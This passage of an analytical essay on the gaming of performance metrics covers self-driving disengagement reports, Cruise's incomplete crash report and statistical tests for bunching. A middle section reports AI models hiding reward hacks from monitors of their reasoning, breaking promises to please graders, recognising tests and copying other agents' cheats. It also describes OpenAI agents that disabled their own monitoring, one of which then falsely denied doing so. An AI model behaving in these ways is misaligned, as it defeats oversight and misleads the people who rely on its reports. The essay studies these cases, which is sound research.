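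Each company decided for itself which events met the definition. The rule did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation", according to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing self-driving data with the public. If a test driver takes over because of roadworks ahead, one company might report it and another might call it a precaution and leave it out. Even the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the old rule much more broadly than the rule's own wording, as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

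Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and published a ranking. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in 2019 Waymo's cars drove 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise's 12,221, Zoox's about 1,700 and Apple's 118. It also explained that these figures were appealing because they were the only standardised measure of the technology that the American public could see. A year later, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reported the leaders' results to two decimal places, with 29,944.69 miles for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise.

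The DMV repeatedly warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. In *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017), Waymo presented a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles as a "four-fold improvement" in its technology, but by 2020 it was arguing that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do. Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement.

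### Easier roads

Test drivers usually intervene less often on freeways than on crowded city streets, so a company can improve its figure by driving more on freeways. Suppose a fleet has one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 5,000 miles on freeways, and neither rate changes from one year to the next:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Freeway miles | 25,000 | 75,000 |
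| City disengagements | 75 | 25 |
| Freeway disengagements | 5 | 15 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,250 | 2,500 |

The figure doubles although the cars are no better on either kind of road. Even if disengagements had become 25% more frequent on both kinds, the fleet would have had 50 this year, and its figure would still have risen to 2,000 miles. A fair comparison applies both years' rates to the same mix of roads. With last year's mix and these higher rates, the fleet would have had 100 disengagements, and its figure would have fallen to 1,000 miles.

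Outsiders could not make this correction from California's reports, because companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove. A drop in city disengagements from 75 to 25 could be due to better cars or fewer city miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the lack of mileage by road type among the problems with basing a safety requirement on the disengagement rate.

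Differences in where companies tested distorted the ranking. In 2019 Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs or on freeways. Cruise drove slightly fewer miles per disengagement than Waymo, but its result may have been more impressive. Nobody seems to have shown that a company chose easier roads to improve its ranking, and a company may have good reasons to start testing on freeways.

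### Apple's "important disengagements"

The evidence that companies read the definition differently is much better. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple's test cars drove 24,604 miles, and the company reported every takeover by a driver and every shutdown by the software, a total of 76,557, or about three a mile. From July 2018 it reported only "important disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Its cars had 28 of those in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The reported rate fell about 6,000-fold, and software doesn't improve that much in a few months, so nearly all of the drop must have come from the change in what Apple counted.

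Apple was open about this, telling the DMV that its earlier reports had been "over-inclusive", according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*. It had a point, because it had told its drivers to take over whenever they met roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle. However, the new category seems narrower than the rule, which covered failures of the technology whether or not they could have caused harm. MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017) describes an earlier letter in which Apple asked for changes to disengagement reporting, partly because inconsistent reports could lead to media coverage.

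Claims Journal then misread the trend, presenting Apple's 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 as a rise from one mile the year before. That one-mile figure seems to be an average over both ways of counting. The 2019 figure was a steep fall from the 2,005 miles of late 2018. Apple may have changed its roads, its software or its definition of a disengagement again, but we can't tell which from the figure.

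### Drivers who wait too long

A test driver can also improve the figure by hesitating to take over, which is more dangerous than changing the test roads or the definition of a disengagement. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving team, said that judging companies by disengagements creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure not to intervene. He did not say he knew of any drivers who had held back.

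Hesitating to take over could cause crashes. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) cite Song and colleagues, who studied the events leading up to crashes and concluded that in 68% of disengagements, a collision would have been imminent if nobody had taken over. The share must be far lower among precautionary takeovers like Apple's, but a driver under pressure has only a moment to decide whether a takeover is precautionary or needed to prevent a collision.

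### California's rules in 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and dropped disengagement reports. Companies had argued that drivers often take over for routine reasons that have little to do with safety, and the DMV agreed. After a 120-day phase-in, companies have to report their mileage and several kinds of event:

- System failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
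- Immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking during testing, when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second.

The system-failure count still depends on the company's judgment of why the driver took over, so a company can call a doubtful case a precaution. Hard braking leaves less room for interpretation because instruments in the car can measure it. But a company could tune its cars to brake just below the limit, and this threshold effect would be dangerous if a pedestrian stepped into the road.

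The definition of an immobilisation also excludes a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives off by itself. When the power failed across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The cars eventually finished their trips, so many of those stops might not have counted as immobilisations.

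The new rules cover more of the driving, because companies must now report system failures, immobilisations and mileage in commercial service as well as in testing. They only ever had to report disengagements in testing. All the companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026), while Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025. A fleet could still lower its failure rate by moving to freeways, however, unless companies also break their mileage down by type of road.

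Companies must also prepare a safety case. The DMV asks them to describe how the evidence supports the case, but does not ask for all the evidence, which it considers too technical and voluminous.

### The crash that Cruise half reported

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Local News Matters (2024) reports that the car did not detect her underneath and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

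The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report such crashes. Cruise filed one report within a day and another within ten days. Both left out the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, and Cruise disclosed it to NHTSA only in an updated report the following month. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit to operate without drivers after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging.

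In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and it later agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) mentions a further $112,500 penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Losing the permit probably mattered more than these penalties. Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all its 950 cars to update their software. It never got the permit back, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

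Federal prosecutors treated the omission as deliberate. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office describes the charge as providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. Cruise admitted submitting a false report, but prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement, so no jury weighed the evidence of intent. In its *Consent Order* with NHTSA, Cruise stated that it had later made a "reasonable, good faith inquiry" into its past reports and added missing details to four of them. This statement does not explain why the first reports left out the dragging.

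Cruise reported the crash but omitted that the car then moved another 20 feet, so a crash count would not have revealed the problem. A safety case for a driverless car might well include the claim that after hitting someone, the car will not move until it is safe to do so. The omitted movement would have contradicted that claim without changing the number of crashes.

The DMV's limited powers may have added to the temptation, because a company has less reason to hide a bad crash if it expects a proportionate response. At the time, the DMV's only formal penalties were to suspend or revoke a permit, although in August 2023 it had persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet after a series of other incidents. Under the 2026 rules, it can also restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area.

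### Crash rates from insurers and police

Insurance claims depend less on what a company chooses to report. Chen and Shladover describe a study in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared damage and injury claims against Waymo with claims against private cars in the same postal areas. Waymo's driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, versus 3.26 property damage claims for human drivers.

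If a robotaxi dents someone's car, the owner has a reason to file a claim whether or not the company considers the event important, so narrow definitions and incomplete reports distort claims figures less. Slow takeovers would not improve these figures either, because they would lead to more crashes and therefore more claims. Police reports have a similar advantage when an officer or the other driver describes what happened.

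Neither source removes the problem of different roads. The Swiss Re study combined San Francisco with Phoenix, which are very different places to drive, and relied on estimates of how far the insured human drivers had driven. Liability claims also leave out crashes that were someone else's fault, and a car that blocks an ambulance may produce no claim. Police records omit many minor bumps, but when Chen and Shladover did their study, robotaxi companies had to report every crash to NHTSA. Comparing those reports with police records of human crashes would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they were.

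Comparing driverless cars with a different group of human drivers can even reverse the result. Cruise announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its benchmark was one human crash per 15,414 miles, which Chen and Shladover think may be too high, partly because the researchers who calculated it may have counted some crashes twice. Chen and Shladover instead compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, leaving out freeways. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than Uber's drivers, but Cruise's crashed more often.

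That comparison has weaknesses too. The Uber data came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic, and Uber's drivers may not have reported every minor collision. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to settle whether the automated cars were safer. Waymo had reported no injuries in its first million driverless miles, but by the rule of three, that was consistent with a true rate as high as three injuries per million miles.

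Longer records reduce the problem of small numbers, but they don't make the analysis independent of the company. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss a later study in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks. They consider such studies stronger evidence than raw crash counts, because NHTSA's reports do not show how far each fleet drove. But the company usually has the best mileage data and an interest in the result, so they want it to publish its methods and let others repeat the analysis where possible.

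### Turning disengagements into an SPI

Herd and Heinemann list how often human drivers intervene as a possible lagging safety performance indicator (SPI). Miles per disengagement, as California published it, did not qualify as an SPI because it had no threshold and was not linked to a claim in a safety case.

A company could build a better indicator from the same events. It might claim that its cars need a human to prevent a collision less than once every 50,000 miles on San Francisco's streets. Freeway miles would not count, so driving more of them would not improve the figure. Precautionary takeovers would not count either, so test drivers would have less reason to hesitate before taking over.

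Someone would still have to decide which takeovers had prevented a collision. Waymo was already recreating disengagements in simulation in 2017, but a company that runs its own simulator also chooses its assumptions, so an outside reviewer would need the original recordings. A company could also follow UL 4600's advice to check early warnings against later harm. If its count of collisions prevented by test drivers fell sharply but insurance claims per mile on the same streets did not, the company would have reason to doubt the count.

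## Advanced AI models that respond to how they are measured

An advanced language model can respond to the measurement itself, unlike the self-driving cars in California, which drove the same way whichever miles and takeovers their owners chose to count. Developers train these models against scores, which can produce behaviour that raises a score without serving the purpose behind it. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and act differently.

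When a model's figures look better than its real behaviour, there are three possible explanations:

- Selection without intent: training makes whatever scored well more common. The model need not know that a score exists.
- Learned pursuit of reward: the model has learned to work out what its *grader* wants, meaning the program or person that scores its output, and to supply it.
- Deliberate deception: the model tries to make people believe something false, either to get a better score or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding retraining.

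Deception and the pursuit of reward can overlap, because a lie may earn a high score. It still matters which of the three explanations is right, because they predict different behaviour when nobody is checking.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of *reward hacking*, passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that works only on the cases in the test. Models often describe such plans openly. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, reports that a model that read another model's reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the other model's actions and outputs.

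Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October 2026, describes an earlier training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it did not affect Google's new model, Argon. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

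Anyone who tracked only the terms would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. The 61% counts words and the other figures concern solutions, so they are hard to compare directly. But suppose that hacks became 26% more common, like the features associated with them, and that there were 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
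| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |

On this assumption, even the number of openly discussed hacks fell by only a tenth. The model may have kept mentioning most of its hacks in fewer or different words.

A made-up set of rewards shows how the indicator could improve while losing its meaning. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem passes the tests 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut costs half a point:

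| | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, the model receives more reward for honest work than for a shortcut it mentions, as the developers wanted, but it receives the most for a shortcut it doesn't mention. If the model sometimes fails to mention a shortcut by chance, training will make the omission more common. A bigger penalty would not help, because it never applies to shortcuts the model doesn't mention.

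This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which someone changes an intermediary. A plan to take a shortcut leads the model to write about it, and the writing determines the count. The penalty changed the writing but not the plan, much as staff in Chicago changed the answers on pupils' sheets without teaching them anything. Unlike the Chicago staff, Google corrupted its own indicator, and did so by mistake. The adversarial variant would require a model with aims of its own, and nothing in these figures requires that.

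In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the increase in hacking, because it covers only what the model wrote. The figures also don't rule out that the model had learned that something was reading its reasoning, though selection without intent is enough to explain them.

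Other developers have run into the same problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which Baker and colleagues deliberately added a monitor of the models' reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the models kept reward hacking and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeated accidents of the same kind as Google's. It warns that observers may then miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. It adds that the damage is limited because Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

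Google cited its own accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, goes further in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argues that messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign than clear and virtuous reasoning, because it suggests that training has put less pressure on the text. If he is right, developers should worry more when the reasoning becomes tidier, even though the indicator looks better.

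### What a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to satisfy its grader is hard to tell from one that aims to do what its developers intended, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

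Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and compared their behaviour. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

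Each set had to cover two parties with opposite wishes, because when the researchers described only one party's wishes, models guessed that others shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

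| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

For their wider tests, the researchers measured such gaps in log-odds, which don't shrink artificially when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

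For the promises, this comes to about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The change of belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by 68.

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. It mostly stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task. A supervisor who saw only the 9% would have thought the model was fairly honest.

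The wider tests used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law more strongly than the early version did. When neither party was the grader, the model's preference for one over the other changed much less, so training had not just made it more responsive to whatever it read. The trend was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on some sets of tasks.

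To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually did, but it failed on three of four sets of tasks when a model trained to please users had to choose between users and the grader. The researchers also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. This training made both models more responsive to their beliefs about the grader. In one coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

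These results are the best evidence here for learned pursuit of reward. A model that had only learned rewarded habits would have no reason to drop them when it read that its grader wanted something else. But the method cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification, because both would do what the grader wanted while being watched. In one transcript, the late version acknowledged in its reasoning that breaking the promise was deception, then broke it in pursuit of a reward. Højmark and colleagues say they picked this transcript for effect. Their evidence of a trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, so other models might develop differently.

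### Recognising a test

English hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring their emergency departments. A model that can recognise tests could similarly change its behaviour whenever it is tested, and a surprise test would catch this only if it looked like ordinary work to the model.

Needham and colleagues concluded in a 2025 paper that language models often detect when someone is evaluating them. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario the task describes. They found that it increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

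Højmark and colleagues tried a simpler way to measure reward-seeking, which was to state in a prompt that the grader and the users wanted different things. Some models treated the statement as a trap. One chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice, so the test would have recorded it as loyal to users when it was trying to please the grader. The researchers therefore trained their models to believe that graders and users wanted different things, instead of stating it in the prompt.

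Models don't always write down that they suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to score well.

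A model can recognise a test and still behave honestly, just as a pupil can answer honestly in an exam. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that metagaming causes no harm in itself. Models also sometimes think a grader is present when there is none. To show that recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to compare what a model does when it suspects a test with what it does when it doesn't. As one warning sign, Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Schoen and colleagues trained models not to scheme. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This could mean that the model was hiding its aims, or that it had learned to behave well only in situations that looked like training.

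### Cheating that spreads among agents

Developers increasingly run models as *agents*, which carry out tasks with little human direction and often work in teams. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether they learn to cheat from one another.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so a perfect score always meant that the agent had cheated.

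Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

Once the shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and had the result accepted, 94% of the agents who saw this cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Bevan and Hood feared that English managers would do the same if they saw a neighbouring manager game a target and keep his job.

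An accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and gives them working code to learn from. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Both the label and the example influence agents, so a cheat that a reviewer rejects can still spread if it stays in the record.

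Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

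That last result suggests that the agents had not acquired a lasting habit. In a separate experiment, agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation. If their first problem had come with a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

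No training took place during these experiments, so selection cannot explain why the same model behaved differently in different conditions. Earlier training may have taught it to aim for a pass or to follow whatever example it sees, and the results are consistent with either explanation. Vaid measured cheating but not attempts to hide it, so the results provide little evidence about deception.

The results also depend on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may change with the set-up. A safer conclusion is that testing single agents can miss the problem. Anyone who had tested only single gpt-5.6-luna agents would have reported a cheating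 rate of 7%.

### Tests built to provoke misbehaviour

A sceptic can object that these experiments penalise good behaviour unusually heavily. In Vaid's experiments, no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the 94% does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The late version of o3 had no safety training, so its 87% does not describe a model that OpenAI would release.

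Some of the apparent cheating may also come from confusion. Vaid's agents had instructions that forbade tricks, but many also read that code would be accepted if it passed, and a reasonable person could be unsure which instruction took priority. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for one older model, gpt-4.1, which suggests that many of its agents had trusted the test. For gpt-5.6-luna, it fell only from 95% to 81%. Other models may treat an odd scenario as a puzzle that they are meant to solve by finding the trick.

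Researchers also choose which scenarios to pursue. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that if the method finds nothing in a new model, the recipe might only have been wrong for that model.

These objections apply more to the rates than to the differences between conditions. The early and late versions of o3 faced the same strange promise, and Vaid's agents saw the same cheat under different labels, so the scenario's strangeness can't by itself explain why the results differed. Test recognition can also bias the results in either direction, because a model may behave worse than it would in real work if it takes the scenario for a game, or better if it takes it for an inspection.

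Safety tests that find no misbehaviour need as much scrutiny as those that do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The absence of sabotage is reassuring only to the extent that Argon did not recognise the tests.

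### Two agents at OpenAI

Unstaged incidents avoid some of these problems. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In each, an agent doing routine engineering work inside the company weakened the systems that monitor OpenAI's models for misbehaviour. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and took ordinary task instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

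A weakened monitor raises fewer alerts, so an indicator that counts alerts would have improved. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet, but suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, which seems to mean that the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks without wanting to escape oversight. Over-persistence could come from selection without intent, if training rewarded finished tasks and seldom punished agents for removing obstacles. It explains the false denial less well. The denial could have been an honest error, but the agent had already considered whether the monitor should stay.

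Two incidents cannot settle the question. OpenAI found them because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often agents leave monitors alone. The company plans to run paired tests, restart agents from the same point many times to see whether the behaviour was a fluke, and examine their internal activity. A paired test could give an agent the same task twice, once with a monitor in the way and once with another component it had equal reason to keep. If the agent removed both equally often, over-persistence would be the better explanation. If it removed the monitor more often, OpenAI would have to ask what the agent gained by doing so.

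## Statistical signs that reported figures have been gamed

Inspectors exposed "corrected" ambulance times using a graph of the recorded times, which had a spike at exactly eight minutes. Other statistical tests for gaming also compare reported figures with those that honest reporting would probably have produced, and the main difficulty is estimating the honest figures.

### Bunching at a threshold

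Ambulance response times depend on traffic, distance and luck, none of which changes suddenly at an eight-minute target. A graph of honestly recorded times should pass smoothly through eight minutes. A peak just before eight minutes and a dip just after suggest that someone has responded to the target. Economists call this "bunching". They first measured it to study taxes and later used the same methods in education, regulation and other fields (Kleven, 2016, *Bunching*).

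The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide for researchers, describes the usual procedure for estimating how many results would have fallen on each side of a threshold if the threshold had not existed. The researcher leaves out the results near the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest and extends the curve across the gap.

Suppose an ambulance service has to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes and records these times for 1,000 calls:

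| Response time | Recorded calls | Calls expected from the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| 5–6 minutes | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 6–7 minutes | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 7–8 minutes | 175 | 120 | +55 |
| 8–9 minutes | 45 | 100 | −55 |
| 9–10 minutes | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 10–11 minutes | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Over 11 minutes | 60 | 60 | 0 |

From five minutes on, the counts outside the gap fall by 20 with each minute, so a straight line fits them. The service met its target by recording 755 calls within eight minutes, but the line implies that it would have recorded 700 without the target.

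If the line implies a count of 120, random variation has a standard deviation of about 11 (the square root of 120), so a count of 175 is five standard deviations too high. In a service with a tenth as many calls, the line would imply 12 and the count would be about 17. Chance alone produces a count that high about one time in ten.

*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler measure. From 2009, New Zealand's target was for 95% of emergency patients to leave the department within six hours. For patients admitted to hospital, the paper measured the spike just before this limit by taking the share who left in the last 15 minutes and subtracting the average share for the 15-minute periods on either side. By 2012 the spike was about 4 percentage points at three hospitals and over 8 at a fourth.

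This shortcut can overstate the amount of gaming. For the ambulance calls above, using one-minute periods, it gives 17.5 − (14 + 4.5)/2 = 8.25 percentage points, although only 5.5% of calls moved. The minute after the threshold is a poor baseline because it has lost the calls that created the spike.

The full procedure also assumes that results move only a short distance, so it can fail when staff reclassify them. If staff put half of all late calls into a less urgent category, the counts halve everywhere beyond eight minutes and no peak appears before that point. Many tests also assume that times can take any value, but real records often use whole minutes. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (Cerqueti and Ventura, 2026) discusses this problem. Tests can also raise false alarms. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that standard methods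 detected bunching too often in simulations with household incomes.

The most serious difficulty is that real effort also causes bunching. English emergency departments had a very large spike in departures at four hours, but Gruber and colleagues estimate that patients whom the target brought under the limit did leave earlier, by 59 minutes on average. Hospital computers warned staff when a patient was approaching the limit, and staff hurried. The same spike included extra admissions that used hardly any hospital resources, which Gruber and colleagues interpret as placeholders to meet the target. A bunching test can measure how strongly people responded to a target, but not whether they worked faster, reclassified patients or altered the recorded times.

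Timing can help separate gaming from real improvement. In New Zealand, most of the benefit to patients came in the first 18 months, but the spikes grew most after that. A spike that keeps growing after the service has stopped improving is more suspicious than one that appears as the service improves.

### Ratios of minor to severe events

If reports of minor events fall while reports of severe ones stay level, people may have stopped reporting the minor ones, as at Network Rail. To estimate how many are missing, an analyst needs a normal ratio of minor to severe events, taken from a time or place with less pressure. If that ratio is $r$, and an organisation reports $S$ severe events and $M$ minor ones, the number missing is about

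$$rS - M$$

Suppose robotaxi fleets normally have ten minor crashes for every severe one, and a company reports 16 severe crashes and 90 minor ones. The formula gives an estimate of 70 missing minor crashes. The test is trustworthy because it relies on severe crashes, but these are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. A fleet that averages 16 severe crashes a year could easily have had 12 or 20, which would have given an estimate of 30 or 110.

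The test also fails if people hide severe events as well as minor ones. At Dallas, 15 of the 52 errors that managers had mislabelled were in the two most serious categories, so the ratio would have changed less than if managers had mislabelled only minor errors. And the true ratio can change without anyone hiding a crash. For example, software that prevents scrapes in car parks but does nothing at high speed would lower it.

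### Comparisons between sites

If one site's figures differ greatly from those of similar sites, an analyst can calculate how often luck would produce such a gap. At Dallas, 8 of 32 incidents that managers had blamed on pilots were really controllers' errors, compared with 14 of 533 at similar facilities. If Dallas had shared the others' rate of 2.6%, investigators would have expected fewer than one. The chance of finding eight or more is

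$$\sum_{k=8}^{32}\binom{32}{k}(0.0263)^k(0.9737)^{32-k} \approx 0.0000014$$

or about 1.4 in a million. This treats the 2.6% as exact, although it too is an estimate. Fisher's exact test avoids that by asking how often 22 errors scattered at random among all 565 incidents would put at least eight at Dallas. The answer is about 8 in a million.

The investigators went to Dallas because of whistleblowers. If they had instead searched 125 facilities for the worst one, they would have had 125 chances to find a result this extreme by luck. The probability would then rise to about one in 1,000, which would still be strong evidence.

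Unequal scrutiny is a bigger concern. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined radar and voice data for all the Dallas incidents but only a sample of that data for the other facilities, so it may have missed some errors elsewhere. Even if it missed three out of every four, making the true rate elsewhere 10.5%, the chance of eight or more at Dallas would be only about 1.5%.

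Comparing sites can rule out luck, but it cannot identify the cause of a difference, and it fails when every site games its figures in the same way. Staff at all four New Zealand hospitals described recording patients as having left while they were still in the department. An honest site can also look like the worst one. Lin and colleagues note that companies reporting self-driving crashes to the federal regulator differ in how much crash information they can obtain, and that several reports may describe one crash. A company with better information could appear more dangerous only because it reports more.

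### Gaps between reported and independent figures

Patient surveys in England and the federal reading test in Kentucky both exposed inflated figures, because the people under pressure did not control the surveys or the test. When comparing a reported figure with an independent one, the analyst's main task is to make sure that both measure the same thing. A constant gap between them may come from different definitions, so a gap that widens after a target takes effect is better evidence of gaming.

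Comparison with an independent figure is also the test most likely to find distorted behaviour, because the other tests mainly detect false or misplaced records. At Bristol Eye Hospital, an independent count of patients losing their sight could have revealed the harm. The independent figure has to cover what the target leaves out, so a second count of first appointments would not have revealed it.

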